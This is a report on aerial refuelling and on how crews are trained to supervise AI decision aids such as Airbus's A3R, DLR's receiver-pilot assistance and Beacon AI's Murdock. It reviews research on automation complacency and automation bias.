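# Training and certifying pilots to work with AI decision support in aerial refuelling and other critical phases of flight

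## How aerial refuelling works and why supervising automation is hard

In aerial refuelling, a tanker aircraft passes fuel to a receiver aircraft while both are in flight. Air forces use it to send aircraft farther, keep them in the air longer, and let them take off with a heavy load and little fuel, then fill up afterwards. The two aircraft fly close enough for a hose or pipe to join them.

Crews have long refuelled aircraft by eye and hand, but software has begun to do some of the work. AI decision support is software that informs, warns or recommends while a person makes the decisions. Automatic boom control, of which Airbus's A3R is the main example, steers the tanker's refuelling pipe while an operator supervises. With either, someone must notice when the software is wrong, sometimes with only seconds to act. An air force has to train that person and decide when they are ready.

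This section begins with how crews refuel in flight without AI decision support. The draft procedures in *Standardizing Automated Air-to-Air Refuelling*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited think tank, also take crewed refuelling as the baseline and add only what automation changes.

### Two ways to connect

In boom refuelling, the tanker carries a rigid telescopic pipe with small wings, called the boom. The receiver's pilot holds a steady position behind and below the tanker. A boom operator on the tanker flies the boom towards a socket on the receiver and extends it until the nozzle locks in. In probe-and-drogue refuelling, the tanker trails a flexible hose that ends in a cone-shaped basket, the drogue, and the receiver's pilot flies a probe into the basket.

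The hardest steering falls to different people in hose and boom refuelling. NATO's refuelling manual, *ATP-56(B)* (2010), makes the receiver's pilot responsible for positioning once the tanker has cleared the aircraft in behind a hose. With a boom, the receiver's crew relies more on the tanker, whose operator calls "forward", "back", "up" or "down" while rows of lights under the tanker's belly give the same directions. With both methods, the tanker's commander controls the formation, and nobody changes position without the tanker's clearance. NATO has since issued a newer edition, *Air-to-Air Refuelling* (2019), so some of the older figures may be out of date.

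Because of this division of labour, an aid for drogue refuelling belongs mainly in the receiver's cockpit, whereas an aid for boom refuelling may serve the boom operator, the receiver's pilot or both.

The boom also moves fuel faster, at up to about 3,650 kg a minute by NATO's figures, compared with roughly 2,300 kg for a hose built into a large tanker's fuselage. Helicopters have to use the drogue because a boom socket is impractical on them.

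### One refuelling, start to finish

Aerial refuelling starts with the rendezvous. The receiver approaches from below and normally stays at least 1,000 feet (300 m) lower than the tanker until its crew has seen and identified the tanker. In several of the standard procedures, it flies about 20 knots faster than the tanker to catch up. A receiver that will use a drogue then stops closing at the observation position, off the tanker's left side. NATO forbids it to approach from directly behind, because distance and closing speed are hardest to judge from there, especially at night. A pilot who misjudges the approach to the observation position flies past the tanker instead of hitting it. The first receiver for a boom may approach from directly behind, though the same difficulty applies.

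When the tanker gives clearance, the receiver moves to the pre-contact position, which NATO calls "astern". This is about 1.5 m behind the basket for a drogue, or about 15 m behind the nozzle and slightly below it for a boom. The pilot must come to a complete stop there relative to the tanker before moving closer. If a boom receiver cannot settle, the crews have to separate at once, because most boom damage comes from receivers that close too fast and run past the forward limit.

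To make contact, a drogue pilot eases forward until the probe enters the basket and latches grip it. The pilot then moves forward another 2 m or so, pushing the hose back onto its drum, until a valve in the tanker opens and fuel can flow. After that, the aircraft must stay within a band of perhaps 7 m. Behind a boom, the pilot holds position while the operator makes the connection, and the lights show any drift. *Evaluation of a real-time simulation environment for helicopter air-to-air refuelling investigations* (Schmidt, Jones and Löchert, 2023) gives six to eight minutes as the typical fuel transfer time for a helicopter, with the pilot holding formation throughout.

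To disconnect from a drogue, the receiver pilot reduces power slightly and drifts back until the hose reaches its full length and the drogue pulls free of the probe. With a boom, either the receiver pilot or the boom operator can release the latch, and the receiver backs away once the boom is visibly clear. The receiver then moves to the tanker's right side and leaves.

At any point, either crew may need a breakaway, an emergency separation of the two aircraft. The tanker's crew calls the tanker's callsign and the word "breakaway" three times, or shows a red light. The receiver immediately disconnects and moves clear. In boom refuelling, it also descends while the tanker adds power and accelerates. In hose refuelling, a sensor detects that the hose is unwinding quickly and brakes the drum, which pulls the coupling off the probe. The tanker holds its heading, and the receiver is responsible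 for separating safely.

### Why the workload is high

Much of the difficulty comes from disturbed air. The receiver has to fly in or near the downwash and vortices behind the tanker. Its own nose also pushes a bow wave ahead of it, which shoves the basket aside just as the probe arrives, so the pilot has to aim at where the basket will be. In *Assisted and Automated Aerial Refuelling*, an overview of work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Jann, Fezans and colleagues found two ways of coping when they interviewed 16 fighter pilots. Some pilots go straight in on a single throttle movement, while others start slightly low and to one side and follow a slanting path. Pilots also watch the basket swing and wait for a lull before attempting contact.

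Aerial refuelling is hardest for helicopters. Schmidt and colleagues explain that the helicopter flies near its top speed while the tanker flies near its slowest, and that the helicopter's engines may have almost no power left to accelerate quickly. In 2015, test pilots trying to refuel helicopters behind the Airbus A400M transport met so much turbulence so close to the tanker's tail that the programme lengthened the hose from 80 to 120 feet. The longer hose passes fuel more slowly, so the helicopter must stay behind the tanker longer.

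Night and cloud take away the visual cues that all of this depends on. NATO's manual warns that flying in formation beside the tanker for a long time is tiring, particularly in cloud, and some pilots will have done this while waiting their turn. Crews cannot always wait for better conditions. *KC-10 Air Refueling* (1995), a US Air Force pamphlet, lists short refuelling tracks, large fuel loads and weather as factors that combine to make the job difficult on operations.

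Eye-tracking by Jann and colleagues showed that pilots keep their eyes outside from the pre-contact position until fuel flows, and hardly look at the instrument panel. They would probably miss a warning there, so an aid has to show warnings in the pilot's line of sight or deliver them by sound or through the controls.

There is also very little time. A receiver closing at 3 knots, or about 1.5 metres per second, covers the last 6 metres in 4 seconds. That speed is within the range that Jann and colleagues consider best for a safe and reliable drogue contact, 3 to 7 feet per second (roughly 1.8 to 4.1 knots). Across that range, the last 6 metres take about 3 to 7 seconds. Schmidt and colleagues give a range of 2 to 10 knots for helicopters, and at 10 knots the same distance takes little more than one second.

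The pilot cannot use all of those seconds. Suppose a pilot needs one second to register a warning and another to decide that it is right. At 3 knots, half the distance is gone by then, and a jet engine still takes a moment to respond to the throttle.

A phase of flight is critical when the crew may not have enough time, height or distance to correct a mistake before it causes an accident. The final approach to contact in refuelling is critical, as are take-off, landing and many in-flight emergencies. This report uses those other situations for comparison where nobody has studied refuelling itself. The comparison is imperfect because refuelling equipment can swing in the wind, unlike a runway.

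### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why handing such a task to a machine and having a human watch is harder than it looks. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which is to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

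People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can signal a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer does the job because it can process more information, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

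Taking over from the automation is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, starting with fine control of when and how much to adjust. An operator who has only watched for months may be a beginner again, and will probably have to take over when something is already wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual. The operator will also lack a feel for the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do so.

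The half-hour limit matters little for a receiver pilot, who is in contact for only a few minutes and has plenty to watch. It is more of a concern for a boom operator supervising automatic boom control. NATO's manual normally allows up to 12 receivers with one tanker at night, so at a few minutes each, an operator could spend far longer than half an hour watching a system that is working normally.

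The takeover problem applies almost unchanged to aerial refuelling, and one version of it predates AI. According to *KC-135 Stratotanker* (2008), the annex to NATO's manual for that American tanker, a receiver that closes too fast can cause the tanker to descend into its path, and the tanker's pilot must be ready to disconnect the autopilot. This may happen after many contacts in which the pilot did not have to intervene.

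Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. When a failure gives no warning and leaves only a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that the system should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. With slightly more time, operators can rely on responses they have made automatic through frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Her example of the very fast case was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft. That contrast is fair for an aircraft flying alone, but an aircraft 6 metres from a drogue seems more like the reactor. However, trouble in refuelling often gives some warning, since a pilot can see excess speed building and stop early.

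Her paper accepts that automation can help. She reported an experiment in which people controlled a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator, which suggests that help is most useful when workload is high. In another experiment, performance fell with a computer aid because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Refuelling is busy enough for pilots to benefit from help, but time is short enough that checking the computer can harm their performance. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may require the greatest investment in training operators, because they so rarely need to step in.

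### Trusting an aid too much or too little

Researchers have names for the ways supervision goes wrong, and a single hypothetical aid can illustrate them. Jann and colleagues tested a headset display that shows a fighter pilot the closing speed on the tanker, and found that pilots made contact more often with such assistance. The hypothetical aid is a version of this display that also advises the pilot to continue, slow down or break away.

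Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. For example, after two hundred good contacts, a pilot may stop comparing the displayed speed with how fast the tanker is growing in the windscreen, even though the sensor is known to be unreliable in cloud. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a boom operator sees "receiver stable" on a screen and clears the receiver forward without looking at it. A single lapse can involve both.

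The resulting errors take two forms. In an omission error, the crew misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. For example, the sensor freezes at 2 knots while the receiver is closing at 6, and nobody calls a breakaway. In a commission error, the crew acts on wrong advice. For example, the aid recommends moving forward when the receiver is already too close, and the pilot adds power.

Under-reliance is the opposite error: rejecting an aid when it is right. Some studies call it algorithm aversion. For example, a pilot who had three false warnings last week might ignore a true one today and hit the basket hard. Under-reliance can be as dangerous as trusting too much, and a training course that taught only suspicion would produce it.

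Training should aim for calibrated trust, which matches the aid's reliability in the current situation. A pilot with calibrated trust relies on the speed display in clear daylight, where it has proved accurate, and checks it closely on a wet night. Constant, moderate wariness would mean trusting the display too little in daylight and too much on a wet night.

Automated help can also change how pilots fly. In a DLR simulator, A400M pilots tried a drogue that steered itself towards the probe over the last few metres. They succeeded more often, but they also approached much more aggressively and had some near misses that more prudent flying would have prevented. Jann and colleagues expected pilots to be more careful in a real aircraft, and distances are harder to judge in a simulator, so the result only suggests what might happen in the air. Still, these were air force pilots, and their flying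 changed within a single test campaign.

### Qualifying a pilot and certifying a system

Crews can use an aid only after two formal decisions. Qualification is the decision that a person may perform a task, and system certification is the decision that crews may use a machine within stated limits. People often blur the two terms. NATO, for example, writes of "Qualification/Certification Training" for crews, and in that sense certifying a pilot means qualifying one.

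Neither finding can replace the other. Engineers might show that the imagined speed display is accurate to half a knot in daylight without learning whether a given pilot would notice it freezing. A pilot's faultless record with the display is also weak evidence that it works in cloud. But the decisions depend on each other. If the safety case for the display relies on a pilot catching a frozen reading within four seconds, someone has to find out whether pilots can. The direct way is failure injection, in which the instructor or examiner deliberately makes the aid fail or give wrong advice and watches what the pilot does.

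Pilots' skills also fade after they qualify, so air forces require currency, meaning that a pilot has performed a task recently enough to be allowed to perform it again. When an aircraft has a decision aid, air forces must decide whether refuelling with the aid and refuelling without it count as the same task. A pilot who has made every contact this year with the display switched on is current in aided refuelling, but may be badly out of practice at refuelling without it.

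## Deciding what the AI does and what the crew keeps

An air force cannot plan training for an aid until it knows which tasks the crew will keep. In aerial refuelling, those tasks vary widely from one aid to another. A Chinese program proposes which receiver should go to which tanker, and an American one prompts tanker pilots through their checks. Germany's DLR has built displays that help a receiver's pilot judge the approach to the drogue, and controls that fly part of that approach. Airbus's automatic boom control makes the connection while the boom operator watches.

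These systems use four different kinds of software, though people call them all AI. Crews need to know which kind they are using, because each fails differently and needs its own check.

### Four kinds of software

Ordinary control software turns measurements into movements using rules that engineers wrote. A car's cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed with the chosen one and adjusts the throttle. Such software behaves the same way every time it receives the same measurements, so engineers can test it thoroughly. It fails when a measurement is wrong, and the crew then sees a smooth movement to the wrong place. It also fails when it needs more force than the engine or control surfaces can supply, and the crew then sees the movement lag.

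Computer vision supplies some of those measurements by finding an object in a camera image, such as the socket on a receiver, and working out its position. Many vision programs learn from example images and are least dependable in conditions the examples did not cover. Glare or rain on the lens may make the program lose the socket altogether, which is easy to notice. If the program mistakes a panel edge for the socket, the error is harder to notice because the program still produces a precise position.

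Optimisation software searches many possible plans for the one that scores best against a goal. It seldom makes arithmetic errors, but the plan may still be bad because a figure was out of date or the goal left out something the crew cares about, and a bad plan looks the same on the screen as a good one.

A language model writes text by predicting likely words, which it learns to do from a huge quantity of existing writing. It can answer questions in ordinary speech, but it can also give a false answer in fluent, confident prose. To reduce that risk, designers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program first looks up passages in the aircraft's manuals and then writes its answer from them, though it can still find the wrong page.

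A check that works on one kind of software may not work on another. For example, a boom operator can see by looking at the receiver that the boom is heading for the wrong spot, but looking outside won't show that a refuelling plan used a fuel figure from ten minutes ago.

### Matching receivers to tankers

The Chinese air force uses its system before the two aircraft meet. Kadidal reports in *PLAAF deploys AI-assisted aerial refuelling system for YY-20 tanker* that the air force's technicians developed it and that a crew first used it operationally on a training mission at the end of 2025. The Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, made it public in March 2026.

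Before that, tankers flew to their assigned airspace and waited without knowing which aircraft needed fuel. Receivers tended to pick the nearest tanker. Some tankers had more work than they could handle while others had none (Malay Mail, 2026).

The new program monitors the airspace around the tanker and calculates how much fuel each friendly aircraft has, including those already in the queue. Liu writes in *China's PLA reveals AI-assisted aerial refuelling tech* that it combines these fuel levels with each aircraft's flight duration and airspace capacity, then recommends which fighter should go to which tanker. The crews decide what to do with the recommendation. An officer in the unit told the PLA Daily that the information lets them "make comprehensive judgements".

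This is a job for optimisation software, though the news accounts mention only "built-in algorithms". Two Chinese research papers suggest what such software can take into account, though neither is about the air force's own program. *Optimization method of air refueling mission assignment based on hard time window* (Ma, Yu and Shen, 2026) describes software that plans refuelling for fighters patrolling several stations. Its main aim is to use as few tankers as possible, but it also accounts for waiting and for how efficiently the tankers use their fuel. Each fighter must get its fuel within a fixed period. To find a plan, the software generates many trial plans and favours choices that appeared in the better ones.

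*Long-Range Transfer Boom Aerial Refueling Task Assignment Method Based on HCC-MOGWO* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assigning refuelling tasks when transport aircraft make a long journey. The method minimises extra time, tanker cost and the risk of the refuelling area, and ranks the receivers in each formation by priority. In simulation, it improved a combined score by 11% over a method that plans in separate stages.

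The two programs could produce different plans for the same afternoon's flying because they optimize for different goals. A plan that uses the fewest tankers leaves the least spare refuelling capacity if one tanker's hose jams. A crew that does not know which goal the software optimizes for cannot tell what the plan gives up to achieve it.

Old data is the other main danger. Suppose the screen shows a fighter with 3,000 kg of fuel. The fighter burns 60 kg a minute and must keep 1,000 kg to reach an airfield, so it can wait about 33 minutes, and the program gives it a slot in 30. If the fuel figure is ten minutes old, the fighter really has 2,400 kg and can wait only about 23 minutes, so the slot comes about seven minutes too late. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the crew may not learn of the problem until the fighter radios them.

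The tanker's crew therefore has to check how old the figures are, whether any aircraft is missing, and what would happen if one tanker dropped out. They cannot repeat the whole search, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, as Bainbridge put it, but they have minutes for this instead of seconds. The officer quoted in the PLA Daily praised the system's results, but neither Kadidal nor Malay Mail reports how much fuel or waiting time it saves, or how often crews overrule it.

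### Prompting the tanker's crew

Murdock, a pilot assistant from the Californian company Beacon AI, assists the crew through much more of the flight. The company tested it aboard working US tankers in August and September 2026, which Beacon AI (2026) called a world first. A News reported, citing the company, that the tests covered five flights and 20 hours on three KC-46A tankers, starting during a military exercise in Florida.

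Murdock reads data from the aircraft's electronics. It comes aboard in a portable case, prompts the pilots to make checks during taxi and take-off, helps to plan routes, and monitors crew fatigue, according to *스타워즈 R2-D2 현실화?* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Beacon AI's April 2026 announcement also lists briefings, weather and the pilots' actions among the data that its platform combines. Army Recognition's *U.S. Special Operations Command to Deploy AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* describes how the system helped with performance calculations, aircraft configuration checks and landing procedures during flight tests in 2025.

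The company says that Murdock never takes control of the aircraft and that the crew makes every operational decision. The pilots still carry out the checks and have to make sure the numbers are right. A wrong take-off speed would appear in the same place and format as a correct one, so a pilot needs a rough idea of the answer beforehand. A missing prompt is harder to catch because there is nothing to see. If Murdock has reminded a pilot about the flaps on fifty flights and gives no reminder on the next, the pilot may assume that the flaps are set.

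None of these accounts describes Murdock advising anyone on the approach to contact or on steering the boom. The flights are evidence about help on a tanker's flight deck, but show little about refuelling itself. Twenty hours is also too short to reveal rare faults. An aid that gave a dangerous prompt once every 100 flying hours, on average, would give none in 20 hours about four times in five.

The company's April announcement does not specify which of Murdock's functions use a language model and which are ordinary calculation. Instructors would need to know this because pilots can check a calculation against a table but have to check a written answer against the manual it came from.

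Other researchers have tested language models in the cockpit. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects one to a flight simulator, where it uses live flight data, the weather and the aircraft's documents to recommend what to do in an emergency. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes a related assistant on a tablet, which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried in a Learjet. Each pilot diagnosed hard-to-interpret faults in flight, both with and without the assistant. The researchers were still analysing the results when the article appeared, so the flights do not yet show whether it helped. A pilot who uses such an assistant must confirm that the procedure it recommends is for the right aircraft and the right fault.

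A correct answer can still be in a form that a busy pilot cannot use. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) compared a voice assistant that gave short prompts suited to the moment with a general language model that could look up aviation knowledge. Pilots with the short prompts avoided most crashes, while most of those with the general model failed. A receiver pilot four seconds from contact has even less time to talk with an assistant.

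Murdock's users will also have to keep up with changes to it. The 2025 tests included a software update by satellite in mid-flight. Beacon AI rates an ordinary autopilot as Level 1 on its own scale. It is aiming for Levels 2 and 3, which include "closed loop" functions that act on what they measure instead of only advising. If the company adds those functions to Murdock, pilots who learned to use it as an adviser will need to learn to supervise it.

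### Helping the receiver's pilot reach the drogue

DLR's aids are instead for the pilot of the receiver. DLR calls an aid assistance if the pilot still flies with the stick, and automation if the machine takes over a task or one of the controls and the pilot sets the target, as with cruise control.

Its two headset displays, the closing-speed scale and one that highlights the drogue, are forms of assistance. In *Design and Assessment of Fighter Pilot Assistance Systems for Air-to-Air Refuelling*, Lachmann, Schmelz and colleagues (2022) designed such aids by breaking the task into steps, having pilots rate what they needed to know at each step, and revising the sketches with test pilots. They also sketched a "Contact Assistance, Status and Warning System", but it was not one of the two displays that Jann and colleagues later tested in a simulator.

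In that study, the displays helped fighter pilots make contact and reduced their workload, and the speed scale improved their situational awareness. Jann and colleagues give no percentages, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also tested the displays in a simulator that did not move.

The displays change what the pilot looks at, but the pilot still flies the whole approach and has to compare the display with the view outside. If the highlight slips half a metre to one side of the real basket, a pilot will probably notice in daylight. The highlight proved most useful in poor light, where the same error is hardest to spot, so training only in good visibility would miss the most important case.

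DLR's other aids act on the controls. One makes up for the engine's slow response by starting with the speed brake, a panel that adds drag, partly open. When the pilot asks for more speed, the brake closes at once, so the aircraft accelerates while the engine catches up. The pilot flies as before, but the aircraft responds faster.

Another mode holds the closing speed so that the pilot can concentrate on aiming the probe. The pilot sets the speed in half-knot steps, and Jann and colleagues recommend a range of 2 to 4 knots, which contains only five settings. The mode is ordinary control software, and its most likely failure is to hold the wrong speed steadily because the measured speed is wrong.

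The tracking mode, by contrast, lines the probe up with the drogue and leaves the closing speed to the pilot. Because the receiver's bow wave pushes the drogue aside faster than the aircraft can follow, the software predicts the push and adjusts its aim to allow for it. In the version for transport aircraft, the prediction depends on the time left before contact, so a pilot who changes speed late also affects the aim.

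*Simulator Testing of Semi-Automated Control Concepts for the Receiver Aircraft* (Weber and Link, 2022) describes modes that each take only part of the control so that the pilot remains in charge. The pilot therefore needs to remember which part the active mode controls. A pilot who believes the speed hold is on when it is off will concentrate on the basket while nobody controls the closing speed.

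German test pilots tried these modes in the fighter simulator and also made manual contacts for comparison. They welcomed the help, but rated the speed modes less useful because most of their effort went into controlling position. They also wanted the tracking mode to predict whether an approach would succeed and to show where they could switch it on. Without that information, a pilot has to judge from the aircraft's movement alone whether the software can handle the approach.

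In the transport aircraft trials, six A400M pilots made more than 400 attempts at contact. To check for the effect of practice, DLR had them repeat the unaided approaches at the end of the day. They had improved, but they still succeeded significantly more often with the aids. This is good evidence that the aids helped beyond the effect of practice, although it comes from six pilots in a simulator, and again without published percentages. The trials compared working aids with ordinary flying, so they don't show how the same pilots would cope if an aid failed.

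One design change in the project removed a problem that pilots would otherwise have needed training to handle. DLR's steerable drogue can move only 1 to 1.5 m from where it would naturally hang. At first it lined itself up with the probe throughout the approach, so pilots could not tell whether they were well placed or about to exceed what the drogue could correct. DLR then made it steer only over the last few metres. Until then the drogue hangs steady in its natural position, and the pilot can judge the approach by it. Changing the design was surely better than teaching every pilot to guess how far the drogue had moved.

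The aids also depend on sensors that find the drogue, which DLR worked on separately using small drones. A camera on the receiver detects seven infrared lights inside the drogue while a laser scanner measures the drogue's position, so either can continue if the other fails. DLR expected an accuracy of 0.5 m within 20 m of the drogue, and better than 0.1 m at the last metre.

The follow-up project, FARAO, runs from 2024 to 2027. According to DLR's *Future Air-to-Air Refuelling Augmented, Assisted and Automated Operations*, researchers are training an AI model to recognise the drogue from artificial sensor data, and will check it against real data from drone flights. A model trained this way may do badly on sights nobody thought to simulate, such as a bent basket. FARAO also aims to automate every phase of refuelling, including the disconnect, and to study whether pilots can trust such a system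 and always know what it is doing. DLR's description gives plans but no results yet.

### Letting the tanker steer the boom

Airbus's automatic boom control, A3R, takes over the most human work, all of it from the boom operator in the tanker. The receiver aircraft needs no new equipment.

The operator flies the boom by hand during the receiver's initial approach, which Airbus (2018) describes as the usual procedure. Meanwhile, computer vision locates the socket. According to Airbus' *A330 MRTT Automatic Air to Air Refuelling* (2026), the images come from the 3D cameras of the tanker's vision system and show the positions of both the receiver and the boom.

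The operator then switches A3R on. According to Airbus (2020), control software then flies the boom and keeps its tip aligned with the socket to within a couple of centimetres. It continuously checks that the receiver is steady and at a safe distance. The software determines the right moment to extend the telescopic section into the socket, then extends it, and fuel begins to flow. After the command to disconnect, it retracts the telescopic section and flies the boom clear. In an emergency, the system can disconnect and move away at once. The operator can take back manual control at any time.

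A3R thus goes beyond decision support, because it decides when to extend the boom, which the operator used to do. During the 2018 tests, The Engineer reported, the operator could extend the telescopic section by hand, have the system keep it at a set distance, or leave the whole contact to the system. An operator who forgets which mode is in use may wait for a movement that won't come, or be surprised by one.

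By April 2020, Airbus had made 120 automatic contacts with a Portuguese F-16 over 45 flight hours, without passing fuel, according to The Aviationist's *An Airbus MRTT Test Aircraft Has Carried Out The World's First Ever* (2020). Airbus (2026) has since announced that Spanish authorities certified A3R on Singapore's tankers. The approval covers both automated and assisted refuelling, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus, Singapore Fully Certify A3R Capability On A330 MRTT*. In its brochure, Airbus promises less work for the operator and quicker contacts, but gives no figure for either.

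A3R stops an operator's tiredness from affecting control of the boom, but somebody still has to notice when the system is wrong, and a tired person will be slower to do so. The brochure's promise of performance "without being affected by human factors" is therefore too strong.

The operator would see different symptoms depending on which part had failed. If the vision software lost track of the socket, the boom might stop following the receiver. If it mistook another feature for the socket, the control software would hold the boom steadily against the wrong spot, and that steadiness could reassure the operator. If the control software could not cope with rough air, the boom would swing or lag. A needless automatic disconnect would do no harm by itself, but several in one night could tempt a crew to turn the system off.

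Newer tankers make checking the software harder in one respect. The Aviationist notes that on the KC-767 and KC-46 the operator sits behind the cockpit and watches camera images instead of looking through a rear window. If the operator and the vision software rely on the same cameras, one patch of glare can mislead both. Training would have to include cases where the picture is poor, and teach that the safe response is to stop the approach instead of trying to work out whether the operator or the software is right.

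Even an alert operator may have too little time. Suppose the boom's nozzle is 1 m from the receiver's canopy and the receiver drifts towards it at half a metre per second, so that they will touch in two seconds. An operator who takes one second to notice and another to decide has no time left to move the boom. At that distance the automatic separation has to work without the operator, as Bainbridge argued for failures that leave only seconds. The operator can do more good earlier, by refusing to switch A3R on for an unsteady receiver or by stopping while the boom is still well clear.

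This makes the operator a supervisor for the part of the job that demands the finest handling. The operator still practises the easier flying during the approach, but makes fewer of the precise final movements that an emergency takeover would require.

Little changes for the receiver's pilot, who must still fly to the contact position, hold it, and break away when necessary. The pilot may see the boom hang back without knowing why. The receiver may be unsteady, or the cameras may have lost the socket, and the pilot should respond differently in each case. The operator therefore has to tell the pilot the reason, and both need to practise those calls.

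That division may not last. Boeing (2025) has demonstrated autonomous boom refuelling in flight as part of its work on the KC-46A and is developing it further. Airbus (2023) describes Auto'Mate, a system that would use cameras, satellite positioning and laser sensors to refuel aircraft without intervention from the boom operator or the receiver's pilot, who would both become supervisors.

### Who has to learn what

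The aid an air force chooses determines whose training it must change. A speed display requires a new course for every receiver pilot who will use it. A3R requires one for the tanker's boom operators, but pilots who arrive from other squadrons or countries can keep almost all of their existing training. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force seeks AI for KC-46 refueling debriefs* reports that the US Air Force wants AI to score refuelling video. Such software works only after landing, so it leaves the tasks in flight unchanged.

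The training needs below follow from the tasks each aid leaves to people and the ways it can fail. No air force or manufacturer has set them out in this form.

| Aid | What people still have to do | What they need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese allocation system | The tanker's crew accepts or changes the plan, and checks the age of the fuel figures and what the plan leaves out. | Judge a plan by fuel, time and spare tankers. Make a new one when data is missing. |
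| Murdock | The tanker's pilots carry out the checks, confirm the numbers and make every decision. | Run a checklist without waiting for prompts. Estimate an answer before reading it. Learn what each software update changes. |
| DLR's speed scale and drogue highlighting | The receiver's pilot flies the whole approach and compares the display with the view outside. | Spot a frozen speed or a misplaced highlight, especially at night. |
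| DLR's speed hold and tracking modes | The receiver's pilot controls whatever the mode does not, and stops a bad approach. | Know which part is automatic. Take that part back during an approach. |
| A3R, for the boom operator | The operator flies the boom at first, chooses the mode, switches A3R on, watches it and intervenes. | Recognise bad tracking and poor camera images early. Stop while the boom is clear. Make contact by hand. |
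| A3R, for the receiver's pilot | The pilot flies to the contact position, holds it and breaks away when necessary. | Keep the usual flying skills. Learn how the automatic boom behaves and what the operator will call when it hangs back. |

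## How crews come to over-rely on an aid: the experiments

Someone still has to monitor every refuelling aid now in use or on trial, and psychologists have spent more than thirty years measuring how well people monitor automation. They have used desktop flight tasks, airliner simulators and a simulated nuclear control room. None of the experiments below involved refuelling, so their error rates do not apply to it, but the conditions under which people stopped checking probably do, at least partly.

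### A steady aid and a busy operator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person then had to catch.

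For some people the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied.

The finding also applies to poor machines, since some people in the steady condition had a routine that was consistently poor. In another version of the experiment, people had nothing to do except watch the systems, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine was steady. Complacency appeared when people had a steady aid and other work to do at the same time.

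The way people divide their attention explains this better than laziness does. If a pilot neglects the steering, the aircraft drifts within seconds and the pilot sees it. If the pilot neglects to check an automated monitoring routine, there is no visible result until the routine fails, and each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next seem less worthwhile. People have more reason to keep checking when the routine's reliability keeps changing.

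A boom operator who supervises A3R while also handling the radio and a queue of receivers is in much the same position as the busy group. An operator with nothing else to do during a contact is closer to the people who only watched, though the sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's worry about longer watches. Relieving operators of other duties during contact might therefore help more than telling them to concentrate, and it would cost less than a course.

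The word "complacency" is awkward here because it suggests a smug or idle operator, yet the same kind of people watched well when they had time. Calling someone complacent also requires knowing how much checking would have been enough. Suppose an operator glances at a secondary display every ten seconds and misses a fault that lasts three. If such faults occur once in several thousand contacts, and each glance takes attention away from the receiver's closing speed, then one glance every ten seconds may be about right, in which case the operator wasn't complacent despite missing the fault. To use the word fairly, an instructor has to measure where the operator looked and compare that with the risk, instead of inferring complacency from the miss.

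### Missed problems and wrong advice

People who rely on an aid can miss an event it fails to announce (an omission error) or follow its wrong advice (a commission error). In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

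Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and wrong advice on another six. Skitka had told the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed the aid's wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown them it was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

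The students followed most of the aid's bad advice, but not out of faith in it. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They already knew the aid could be wrong, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to train crews by telling them so.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the gap between the groups should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down their average scores, and its middle row is the last row minus the first.

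| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 on which it gave no prompt or wrong advice | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid added about 11.2 correct responses and caused about 6.2 mistakes when it failed. It helps overall if every event matters equally, but does harm overall if a mistake made when the aid fails matters more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary mistake (11.2 / 6.2). In refuelling, the difference could easily be larger. For example, an aid that prevented eleven late radio calls but caused six late breakaways would raise the average score while making the operation more dangerous.

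The unaided students did much better on those twelve events than on the other 88, perhaps because the twelve were easier to spot, so the loss may look worse than it was. On the six unannounced events, even a wrong response counted as noticing.

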